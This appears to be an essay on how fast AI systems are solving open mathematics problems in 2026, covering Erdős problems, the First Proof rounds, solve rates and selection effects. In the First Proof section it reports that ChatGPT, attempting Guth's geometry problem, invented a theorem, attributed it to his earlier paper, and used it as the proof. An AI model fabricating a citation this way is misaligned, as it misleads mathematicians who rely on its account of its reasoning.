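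### Why models may lack a "nose"

Gowers calls the ability to tell when one is making progress a "nose". Discussing open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro gave him the distinct impression that LLMs did not yet have it to the extent that people do. The model often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Its responses also often ended with the claim that it had not answered the question but had reduced it to a narrower, more precise one. This sounded promising too, until it had happened five times with no obvious progress, by which point a mathematician with a good nose would already have become suspicious.

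This is one person's experience with a model older than the one behind the August results. Gowers adds two reasons why training might not fix the problem. The first is that published mathematics consists mostly of proofs with the dead ends removed, so a model trained on it gets few examples of people choosing between fruitful and fruitless directions. Students don't see many either, but they learn a lot about making these choices by doing research.

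The second is that a fast searcher has less need to prune. A person who can try only a few ideas a day has to choose them well, but a system that can try thousands may succeed with methods too inefficient for a person to use. Nobody will notice the inefficiency until the problems are deep enough that even the system has too many paths to search. Its early successes would then be a poor guide to how it will do on deeper problems.

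Gowers does not rule out that models will develop a sense of which approaches are promising through training anyway, perhaps within a year or two. Companies already train models partly by having them attempt mathematical problems and rewarding correct answers. He suggests also penalising a model that explores too many dead ends or takes its answer from the literature. This might lead it to work more like a human, and help with problems on which AI has so far made little impact.

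Some evidence suggests that newer models search better as well as more. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of budget on Problems 74 and 126 without solving either. Astra solved both with less than half the tokens that Sol's $300 budget would buy. This was probably not luck, because Astra solved both problems again in every further attempt. So its advantage did not come from trying more things. Better pruning would explain it, but so would wider knowledge or greater skill with Lean.

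### Many agents instead of good judgement

Perhaps AI can do without an intuition for which steps are promising if enough copies work together. If the copies only make the search faster, they help little. With ten options per step, a thousand copies can search only three steps deeper than one copy in the same time. But copies can also prune the search by warning one another about dead ends and criticising one another's ideas.

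Two days before Gowers's post, Anthropic described a case of this kind. One of its employees, who is not a mathematician, had asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a then-open conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When he asked again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they showed that it holds in at least 67.2% of cases, up from the previous best of at least 41.6%. If all 60 agents worked throughout, they put in about 2,160 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person. The second attempt may have done better because the agents refereed one another's work, or only because it was longer.

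People also do some of the pruning by choosing which problems a model works on. After OpenAI's August announcement, Levent Alpöge gave Claude Fable the same ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Zvi reports that he had solutions to five within 24 hours. Fable had been available before the announcement, but Alpöge now knew that another model had solved these problems, so he didn't risk wasting time on ones that were far too hard. Zvi adds that people who try models on other unsolved problems succeed less often.

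### Deep idea or forgotten theorem

Gowers's account is hard to test by looking at the proofs themselves. He reports that experts are often amazed at first when AI solves a problem, but decide on closer inspection that the approach was not very new and that a suitable expert could have found it with a small hint. This fits his picture of a machine that tries many known ideas. But plenty of good human ideas also look obvious afterwards, and the small hint may be what a good instinct for which ideas to try supplies.

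An expert can just as easily make the opposite mistake, and credit deep thought for an idea that came from a paper the expert has never read. Henry Yuen had spent years on quantum parallel repetition, the subject of one of the August results, and had proved a weaker version of the theorem in 2016. In comments that Zvi reprints, Yuen writes that Astra's proof starts where his paper left off and gets further with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know. He could not say why anyone would have thought to try them. The key step might have taken a leap of insight, or it might have been routine for someone with the right background.

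Similar questions arose in September, when Tristan Buckmaster announced a result about the equations of fluid flow that he had found with Alpöge. OpenAI made its Navier–Stokes announcement the same week. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell this from a significant new idea.

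Gowers therefore proposes an experiment with models that are weaker than the latest ones and have had limited exposure to the mathematical literature. Researchers would give them a carefully designed set of problems and look for features shared by the problems the models solve. If his account is right, the models should mostly solve problems that have short solutions or that can be solved by trying many things, and they should do badly where the search is deep and has many branches.

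For Gowers's experiment, someone would have to train a model without most of the mathematical literature. Withholding papers from an existing model would not be enough, because it has probably absorbed much of the literature in training. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, although in an earlier benchmark, OEIS Open, such a collection had made no difference to how many conjectures a model could settle. If the newly trained model failed on the deep problems, the cause might be poor pruning or a lack of mathematical knowledge.

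## Which open problems are within reach

The throughput argument depends on there being plenty of open problems that a better mathematician could solve. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set AI agents to work on open problems, listed 57,410 of them in late November 2026. But a given system may be able to solve only a small number with a realistic budget, even if it is a very good mathematician.

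### Problems that have already defeated people

People have usually tried and failed to solve a well-known open problem. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) collects nine mathematicians' views on an extreme case, the unit-distance problem. Noga Alon of Princeton believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem at some point.

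Solving an old open problem means succeeding where a whole community has failed for decades, which is much harder than beating any one mathematician. Suppose problems range in difficulty from 0 to 200, with new questions spread evenly over that range. The best single mathematician can solve everything up to 80, and all mathematicians together, given enough time, can solve everything up to 100. An AI system that can solve everything up to 95 is better than any person, because it solves 47.5% of new questions and the best person solves 40%. But it solves nothing on a list of old open problems, because mathematicians have already solved everything up to 100, and this selection effect hides the system's advantage.

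The First Proof project avoids this by using questions that are new to everyone except the people who contributed them. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, describes its second round in his essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026). Mathematicians from many fields contributed ten research problems. They had solved the problems but had never posted the solutions online. Four AI systems attempted them, and for seven of the ten, expert referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. By contrast, GPT-5.5, a model from the same period, solved none of the 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from his own website.

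Selection explains only part of that gap. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the First Proof contributors already had short proofs, so every problem was certain to be solvable. The systems could also answer in ordinary prose instead of Lean.

Real difficulty doesn't run along a single scale either. Bloom lists four things that a mathematician needed in order to find the unit-distance counterexample:

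1. to spend significant time on the problem;
2. to try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it;
3. to think it worth generalising Erdős's grid to other number systems;
4. to know enough of a distant subject, class field theory, to finish the job.

Bloom doesn't estimate how many mathematicians meet each condition, but if one in ten did, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. OpenAI's model met all four. A system that is worse than people overall can therefore solve a problem they couldn't, if the obstacle was that few people had the necessary combination of interests and knowledge. So failure on old problems is weak evidence that AI is worse than individual mathematicians, and success on a few is weak evidence that it is better across the field.

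### Problems that hardly anyone has tried

Nobody has worked seriously on some other open problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" on Bloom's website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Problem 728 really was open when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price solved it with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods.

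Bloom has criticised the use of his whole list as a measure of AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. In April 2026, after some people had concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial, he published a list of the ten best. It included the unit-distance problem, and he did not expect AI to solve any of the ten within a month.

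This mixture is one reason why AI solved Erdős problems first. A model of almost any strength can solve something on the list. The problems also tend to be short and stated in elementary terms. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, says that for every whole number *n* above 2, 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top, such as 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. A model needs little background to understand the question, and a person can state it in Lean without first defining many new objects. Most of the problems come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to LLMs than other areas. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told the magazine that AI companies had also realised they could use the list as a benchmark, so they gave it unusual attention.

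The mathematicians who spoke to Quanta did not settle whether this success would carry over to other fields. Alon said that the models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done", and he expects many good mathematicians, perhaps most, to use them. Bloom told Physics World in May that AI seemed to do much better at some types of mathematics than others. He and three colleagues soon used techniques related to the unit-distance counterexample to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products, for real numbers. The version for whole numbers is still open.

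There is more direct evidence that AI could already produce results outside Erdős's subjects. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions a paper in arithmetic geometry that Google DeepMind's system Aletheia produced without human intervention, and OpenAI's August results included some in group theory and convex geometry. These examples don't show what share of problems AI could solve in each field.

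What a model can solve also depends on how people use it. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was.

### How a supply of solvable problems runs out

Suppose that mathematicians have written down 10,000 open problems, that 5% of them are within reach of the best AI system, and that people using it solve 100 a month. After five months, they have solved all 500 reachable problems and can solve only newly posed ones. If mathematicians pose 200 new problems a month and 5% of those are within reach, output drops from 100 a month to 10, even though the system has not become any worse.

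The table shows this example over a year, with the ten new reachable problems included from the first month. In the last row, a better system arrives in month 7 and brings 10% of all problems within reach.

| Situation | Solved in months 1–5 | Month 6 | Months 7–12 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 solutions a month at most | 500 | 60 | 60 | 620 |
| 200 solutions a month at most | 550 | 10 | 60 | 620 |
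| Better system from month 7 | 500 | 60 | 600 | 1,160 |

Doubling the system's speed adds nothing to the year's total, because the system runs out of problems it can solve sooner. A better system nearly doubles the total without working faster, because it can solve problems that the old one could not. If mathematics works like this, new results should come in bursts after each improvement in AI, with quiet periods between them.

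Slow output can therefore mean either that a system is weak or that it has already solved the open problems within its reach. In the second case, the slow period follows a burst of results, and the system should still do well on newly posed questions. A weak system would have had no burst and would do badly on new questions.

On Bloom's website, for example, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems were open at the end of October 2025, and 652 of 1,217 were open by August 2026. The number of solved problems rose by 145 in about ten months, but the number of open ones fell by only 33 because the list grew by 112. In the twenty months to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, so the monthly rate rose from between five and six to between fourteen and fifteen. Both rates include human solutions and old solutions that somebody rediscovered, and some of the problems added to the list may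 already have been solved.

Bloom hoped from the start that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% on the 68 conjectures is only weak evidence that the easy problems are gone, because Bloom chose those 68 for their difficulty and the score would probably have been low anyway.

Running out of solvable problems is not a good explanation for why there was no flood of new theorems in August 2026. Astra was new and OpenAI had not released it, so nobody outside the company could have used it to solve all the problems within its reach. If even 1% of the problems on Left to Solve were within reach, that would be 574 problems. But many of them may be of little interest, since the site also collects conjectures from a large online catalogue of number sequences.

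New problems seem to have played a small part in AI's work so far. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI, and only 36 of them date from 2026. The 36 is probably an undercount, because a question posed and answered in the same paper rarely gets a name. The standard for "open" is also loose. The oldest problem listed as fully resolved is a question that Ramanujan posed in 1913 and Trygve Nagell answered in 1948.

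### Good problems as a scarce resource

In a post on the social network Mastodon on 8 September, Tao (2026) argued that mathematics can run short of good problems even though anyone can invent new ones, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. One could ask for the 10^10^10th digit of π, for example, but the answer would probably lead to no further mathematics. A good problem reveals connections to other questions, and is neither too easy nor too hard for people to learn from trying it. Tao thinks that mathematicians and AI companies are now mining such problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

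In the stock-and-flow example, this means that the 200 new problems a month have to be good ones. Tao (2026) argued later in the thread that AI could reduce the number of good new problems. Mathematicians used to find promising problems near the boundary between easy and hard ones, but AI has blurred that boundary in many areas. There is no clear new boundary between what AI can and cannot solve, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies don't disclose their failures. Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep their best questions to themselves.

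In *Math 2.0* (2026), a set of slides from October, Tao writes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. Good problems that an AI system is able to solve can still be scarce when many hard problems remain.

This shortage of problems could hold back a system that was better than people only at solving them. It does little to defend the claim that AI is better at mathematics as a whole, because mathematics also includes finding good questions. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A system that was also better at finding questions would add to its own supply of problems, as long as mathematicians thought its questions were worth answering.

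### Are counterexamples easier for AI?

Gowers observed that AI's most famous successes were nearly all counterexamples or constructions, and he cited those for the unit-distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, non-sofic groups and multicolour Ramsey numbers. If AI were good only at finding counterexamples, most true conjectures would be out of its reach.

This distinction had mattered to Gowers in May, when he misheard the news about the unit-distance conjecture and thought OpenAI's model had proved it. He spent the evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved the conjecture, which he found "a big relief". A proof had seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He did not claim that the model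 had done this.

By August he doubted that the logical form of a statement was what mattered. His example is Vinogradov's theorem, which says that there is a number *N* such that every odd number above *N* is a sum of three primes. Formally, such an *N* is a counterexample to the claim that above every number there is an odd number that isn't a sum of three primes. But nobody would call the theorem a counterexample, because all the difficulty is in proving something about every large odd number.

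One of Astra's solutions has the same feature. Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a graph, which is a network of points and links, so that linked points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, for any function *f*(*n*) that grows without limit, however slowly, some graph needs infinitely many colours even though every part of it with *n* points needs only two after at most *f*(*n*) links are deleted. Astra disproved this. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the result as a disproof by counterexample, where the counterexample is a function *f* that grows slowly enough. But the work was in proving a general theorem, that for this *f* every graph that meets this deletion condition needs at most three colours.

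Gowers adds that mathematicians search for objects of some kind in almost every proof. Someone who wants to prove a statement by induction, for example, may have to find a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one case to the next. A special talent for existence questions would therefore help with theorems as well. He suspects that the method of search matters more, and guesses how well LLMs would do with most of the eight methods he lists:

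| Method of finding an example | Suited to LLMs? |
|---|---|
| Try standard examples one after another | Yes |
| Build the object in stages, meeting one easy condition at a time | Yes |
| Pick an object at random and show that it probably works | Yes, unless the probabilities need new ideas |
| Show that all but a negligible set of objects work | Yes |
| Combine basic examples by standard constructions | No guess |
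| Leave the object unspecified and let the proof show what it must be like | Less so |
| Try to prove that no example exists and learn from the failure | Less so |
| Make a guess, find out what is wrong with it and improve it | Less so |

The three methods marked "less so" depend most on a "nose" for progress, which Gowers thinks is weaker in LLMs than in people.

Another reason for the run of counterexamples may be that when everyone believes a conjecture, many people look for a proof and hardly anyone looks for a counterexample. This explanation fits the unit-distance conjecture well. Bloom thinks that most of the human effort went into trying to prove it, and Schneier on Security argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to disprove it would probably have succeeded, but that no such expert had a reason to try. The explanation does not fit the non-sofic group. Mathematicians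 had published several proposals for constructing such a group, and Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed there was none.

In his comments on the unit-distance result, Gowers also sketched a measure of difficulty that treats proofs and counterexamples alike. Take the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the argument, and suppose that it is *k* bits long. Someone without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible sets, so the difficulty is roughly

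2^*k* + *t*

where *t* is the time needed to complete the argument with the right hints. Ten bits allow 1,024 possibilities, and forty bits allow about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" is a single bit, although it was worth more than that here because so few people expected one to exist. Gowers's impression is that the unit-distance counterexample needs only a fairly short set of hints. His hunch is that Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture, on how many different distances a set of points must have, would need quite a bit more. If he is right, what puts a problem within reach of AI is a short set of hints, whether the answer is a proof or a counterexample.

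Astra solved five of Bloom's 68 conjectures over all attempts, and three of those solutions were proofs. This gives little support to the idea that AI needs counterexamples to solve conjectures.

### Problems too hard for any solver

Some problems may be out of reach however good the solver is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo argue for this from results in logic. They measure the difficulty of finding proofs by the difficulty of deciding, given some axioms and any statement, whether the statement follows from the axioms. For a wide range of mathematical theories, this task is extremely hard or impossible for a computer. They conclude that significant open questions will remain inherently difficult to settle despite advances in AI.

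In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement and every set of axioms, whether the statement follows from the axioms. Even where an algorithm exists, it may be useless in practice. For example, an algorithm can decide any statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed that for some fairly short statements of this kind, any proof or refutation is too long for anyone to produce.

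These results concern infinite families of statements, but mathematicians ask particular questions. A machine that must fail on some statements could still succeed on every one that people care about. Dean and Naibo acknowledge this gap and try to narrow it by looking at what automated methods had achieved. The successes they examined were claims that some number or other finite object has an easily checked property. A computer can confirm such a claim by trying one candidate after another, but it can't confirm a claim about all numbers that way.

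The results of 2026 have made this part of Dean and Naibo's case out of date. Astra proved Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which says that every graph with enough links contains every tree (a connected network without loops) of a certain size. The conjecture covers infinitely many graphs, so nobody could have proved it by checking them one at a time. Dean and Naibo had themselves noted that a proof is also a finite object, and that a machine could in principle find one by brute force.

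A few problems may have no answer that anyone can prove. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but it may be impossible to prove which from the usual axioms of mathematics. Problems can also be unsolvable for more ordinary reasons. In an earlier Epoch AI benchmark, each solution must be an object that a computer can check. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of this kind, so a perfect solver would score only 60% to 90%.

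All these limits apply to people as much as to machines, and people still solve open problems every week. The problems that mathematicians will solve in the next ten years are, by definition, within human reach. If AI were better than every human at every part of mathematics, and companies ran as many copies as there are mathematicians, each a hundred times faster than a person, they could do those ten years of work in about five weeks. The hardest problems might remain unsolved, but the AI would first produce a large number of new results.

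## How many problems were tried, and how many were solved

OpenAI published ten successes in August 2026 but did not report how many problems its model failed to solve. The solve rate was 100% if the model attempted only those ten problems, and 1% if it attempted 1,000 and solved only those ten.

Noam Brown said that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. Astra later scored 2 out of 68 on Bloom's conjectures. At that rate, ten solutions would take about 340 problems and, at $300 a problem, cost about $100,000, which is very little for OpenAI. This rough estimate assumes that OpenAI's problems were about as hard as Bloom's, but OpenAI didn't publish its list. Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, notes that on 3 August OpenAI also withdrew its claim about the ten solved problems that there had been no progress on the main results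 for at least a decade. The proof that non-sofic groups exist builds on a 2019 paper by Kun and Thom.

Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements of AI successes "a numerator without a denominator". They cite a lecture in which Tao complained that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and the overlap with published work. Each omission tends to make a system look better than it is. Tao has also made a deliberately weak claim about AI, that some tools will manage some research tasks in some fields "with some non-trivial success rate". Ten successes are enough to show that the tasks are possible, but checking even this claim requires a count of failures.

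### Seven hundred Erdős problems in a week

Google DeepMind did publish its failures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of the research agent Aletheia, from 2 to 9 December 2025, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. Aletheia is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model and includes a verifier, which reads each answer and rejects those that look wrong. Mathematicians graded the answers the verifier let through, except for 12 that were too ambiguous to mark.

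| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers the verifier let through | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions, whole or partial | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new solutions to a whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

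Fifty of the 63 correct answers addressed a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Usually Aletheia had chosen a valid but unintended meaning for a technical term, and sometimes the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Of the remaining 13, eight already had solutions in the literature. The answer to Problem 1089, for example, appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by two mathematicians who seem not to have realised that they had settled an Erdős problem.

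The solve rate is therefore 9% or 0.3%, depending on what counts as a solution. The throughput argument is about new results, so it depends on the figures at the bottom of the table, which are also the least stable. Feng and colleagues had nine apparently new solutions before they finished searching the literature. They published five, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* later gave the number as four. The figures could also be too low, because nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some may have been correct.

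At a rate of five new solutions per 700 problems, producing a thousand solutions would take 140,000 open problems, more than twice as many as Left to Solve lists. The solutions would also be minor. DeepMind's experts judged that none of the five was worth a research paper on its own, and that one followed immediately from known results. More attempts with this system could not have produced many important theorems, so the main limit in December 2025 was the system's ability.

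Feng and colleagues followed Tao's advice and published the full breakdown. They observe that people who say AI is speeding up science tend to present only the cases where it did. This leaves out the hours experts spend on wrong answers, and 137 of the 200 graded answers were wrong.

A later campaign used Lean to check the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then translated into Lean. The agent settled nine statements, or 2.5%. Because some problems have several parts or variants, these nine came from only seven problems, and the agent clearly settled four of them. The count is uncertain because of cases like Problem 741, which involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, a term that can be defined in several ways. The agent disproved the statement for one definition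 and proved it for another, and a third version is still open.

Tao's wiki is a good source on what AI has contributed to Erdős problems, but one can't calculate a solve rate from it. People used different models on different problems, with different amounts of help, and nobody set a budget in advance. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the wiki as an "observational register of heterogeneous activity", in contrast to a test with a fixed set of problems. When Feng and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, they counted eight Erdős problems that language models had solved without human help and three that they had partly solved, but the total number of attempts is unknown.

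### First Proof

First Proof avoids both the selection effect in old open problems and the risk that an answer is already in print. In its first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They already knew the answers, which had never appeared online, and posted them in encrypted form for a short time before revealing them.

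A model can't have memorised the answers to such questions, and nobody chose them on the grounds that other mathematicians had failed to solve them. Each one has a known proof, so a system that fails has missed something that a person found. The drawback is that the questions are small. The proofs in the first round were at most five pages long, and many of the questions were lemmas, the minor theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one.

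According to the reporter Joe Howlett in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), public chatbots answered two of the ten questions when the organisers tested them. OpenAI announced six correct answers from an internal model, but a mathematician soon found an error in one. Google got six right, including some that OpenAI had missed.

The companies had run their own tests, which led to a dispute about how much people had helped. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. For some questions, they chose the best of several attempts. The model was still in training, and at first it could answer only the two questions that the public chatbots had also managed. It answered at least three more as training continued. The score of five out of ten therefore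 combines the results of several versions of the model, and it depended on repeated attempts and some human judgement. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that once people are involved at all, it is very hard to say how much of the work the AI did.

For the second round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran all the tests themselves. They accepted only systems based on public models. Each system received ten new questions and had 24 hours to answer them without any further human input. About thirty experts then refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. The combined score of seven out of ten hides large differences in individual scores and costs:

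| System | Main model | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

A question counts as solved here if the referees asked for no more than minor revisions. Technical faults disrupted Momus's run and caused ProofCouncil to lose one question. The three university systems call a model many times and have it check and revise its own work. UCLA's cost 41 times as much to run as ChatGPT on its own and solved the same five questions. ProofCouncil solved two that ChatGPT missed, and the referees admired its new approach to one of them, on random heat flow.

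The time people needed to solve a problem poorly predicted whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy needed four to five months of serious effort to prove a theorem about lattices, and ChatGPT proved it for $11. Larry Guth of MIT solved a geometry problem in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but none of the systems made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT's attempted proof relied on a theorem that it invented and attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The invented theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove.

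Fifty per cent may understate how well ChatGPT would do on typical questions of this size. The organisers had first tried the candidate questions on several weaker models and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published work. The weaker models solved none of the ten questions that the organisers kept. But ten questions is a small sample. A system with a true solve rate of 30% would still get five or more right about 15% of the time.

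Still, by June 2026 anyone could buy a model that answered about half of a set of fresh research questions, at $12 per question. Mathematicians come across such questions all the time, so the number of attempts could well have limited the output of small results like these. But such lemmas usually end up inside longer papers, and nobody would have called a large number of them a flood of new theorems.

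### Could older models have made the August discoveries?

The August results offer a way to test whether a lack of attempts also kept major problems unsolved. If a model already on sale could have solved them, they were open partly because nobody had made the right attempt.

Soon after the announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk wrote in a comment reprinted by Zvi that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. If they did this unaided, paying customers could have settled one of the most important questions in group theory before OpenAI did. But the comment includes no prompts or transcripts, and the models may have found OpenAI's proof by searching the web, since it was already online.

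Levent Alpöge's experiment with Fable is better evidence. He reproduced five results, though not the non-sofic group. Fable had no internet access, and it found basically the same argument as Astra only for Ehrhart's conjecture, so it was probably not repeating proofs it had seen. The five included quantum parallel repetition, which Henry Yuen had spent years on. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on it a month before the announcement, and it hadn't got very far. So at least one expert had thought to ask an AI, but asking an older model was not enough.

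In another case, the timing makes a hint from OpenAI unlikely. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a second disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, by a mathematician named Zhou with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, as independent of OpenAI's work and concurrent with it. Zhou found one pair of different groups with the same algebra, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of them. It is hard to know how much of the idea came from Sol. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found with Fable in July is also evidence that public models could make major discoveries when asked, since nobody knew then that the conjecture was false.

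The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Adamczewski and Bloom. The four models that they tested besides Astra, including Sol and Fable 5, made 272 attempts on Bloom's conjectures and solved nothing. A model with a true solve rate of *p* would fail on all 68 conjectures with probability

(1 − *p*)⁶⁸

if its chances were the same on each and independent. This is about 5% when *p* is 4.3%, so 68 failures still leave room for a solve rate of a few per cent. But they do make it unlikely that Sol or Fable could have solved a large share of famous problems if only somebody had asked.

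This test may be slightly unfair to AI, because Bloom chose from the problems that were still open in August. OpenAI had just solved numbers 146 and 183, which he considers famous problems in their field. If he had drawn up the list in July and included both, Astra would have solved 4 out of 70 instead of 2 out of 68, raising its solve rate from about 3% to only about 6%.

### How much of a hint is it to know that a problem is solvable?

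When Alpöge posted his results, the AI critic Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for not having a control group. OpenAI could have given the same problems and budget to an older model before announcing that Astra had solved them. Zvi agreed that this would have been more responsible, but pointed out that Alpöge had known where to look.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 famous open problems are within a certain model's reach, and that it solves those half the time. Someone who doesn't know which ten they are has to try all 1,000 and will get about five solutions, a solve rate of 0.5%. With a list of the ten, they would still get about five solutions, but the solve rate would be 50%. The model is equally good in both cases. The list only saves 990 failed attempts, which would cost $297,000 at $300 each. That is far beyond most mathematicians' research budgets, but an AI company could easily pay it.

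If the hint was only that the problems were solvable, the objection explains why the number of attempts was the limit. Attempts on unselected problems mostly fail, and few people would pay for hundreds of failures. Zvi compares this to computer security, where many models can find a flaw when pointed to the right piece of code, but few can find it in a whole program.

OpenAI's announcement also revealed which way each answer went. This hint should save about half the work, or more when nearly everyone believes the wrong answer. The second round of First Proof suggests that AI can often manage without it. Counting a question as solved if at least one system solved it, the systems solved two of the four questions that told them what to prove and three of the four that asked an open yes-or-no question. One of the open questions asked whether a certain space had a simple shape. The mathematicians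 who set it had spent two or three hours trying to prove that it did before they looked for a counterexample. All four AI systems found one. Eight questions are too few to measure the value of the hint, and Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to another of them.

A precise target is a more valuable hint. Anyone who asks a model to prove OpenAI's new lower limit for the permanent is telling it exactly how strong a result is possible, which Astra had to discover. Giving a model an intermediate step to prove is a similar hint. Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks the main new idea in the non-sofic proof was a single proposition that strengthens the work of Kun and Thom. Experts could probably have proved it, he writes, but might not have thought to state it. Countless similar statements are false or unhelpful, and an AI system can try many of them. He saw an early version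 of OpenAI's proof on 31 July, and by the evening of 1 August he had used the same proposition to construct a different kind of non-sofic group.

Just knowing that non-sofic groups exist would not have given him that proposition. If Sol and Fable found proofs without seeing OpenAI's, they had to come up with something comparable themselves, and the hint did little more than persuade somebody to ask. If they had seen the proof or a summary of it, their task was much easier. A fair comparison would run Sol, without internet access, on every problem OpenAI gave Astra, including the ones Astra failed to solve. That would show how many of the August results needed only someone to try, and how many needed a better model.

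## The delay between finding a proof and making it public

A new proof isn't visible to the public until somebody publishes it. The delay can be short, as it was for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set its agents to work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The agents found a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI then offered a joint release to Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, whose work had started the rumours, and announced the result on 8 September.

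Authors take longer to publish a proof if they want to understand it first. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof of their result on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. They verified it in Lean on 22 August, then spent about two more weeks trying to understand the machine-written argument and make it readable. They were still unhappy with the text when they published it in early September.

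| Step | Who does it | Time in recent cases | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the proof | An AI system using Lean, or expert readers | 17 hours to a week with Lean | An error, or a formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| Searching for earlier work | The company's staff and models, then outside specialists | Outsiders found missing credits within days | A published solution |
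| Writing up | People, usually with a model's help | About two weeks for Buckmaster and Alpöge | An argument that nobody can follow |
| Deciding to release | The company or the authors | Two days for Navier–Stokes, at least 15 for the October results | Outside advice, or a wish for secrecy |

Journal refereeing takes longer than any of these steps, but it hardly affects when a result becomes public, because mathematicians and companies usually post their work online first.

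### Searching for earlier work

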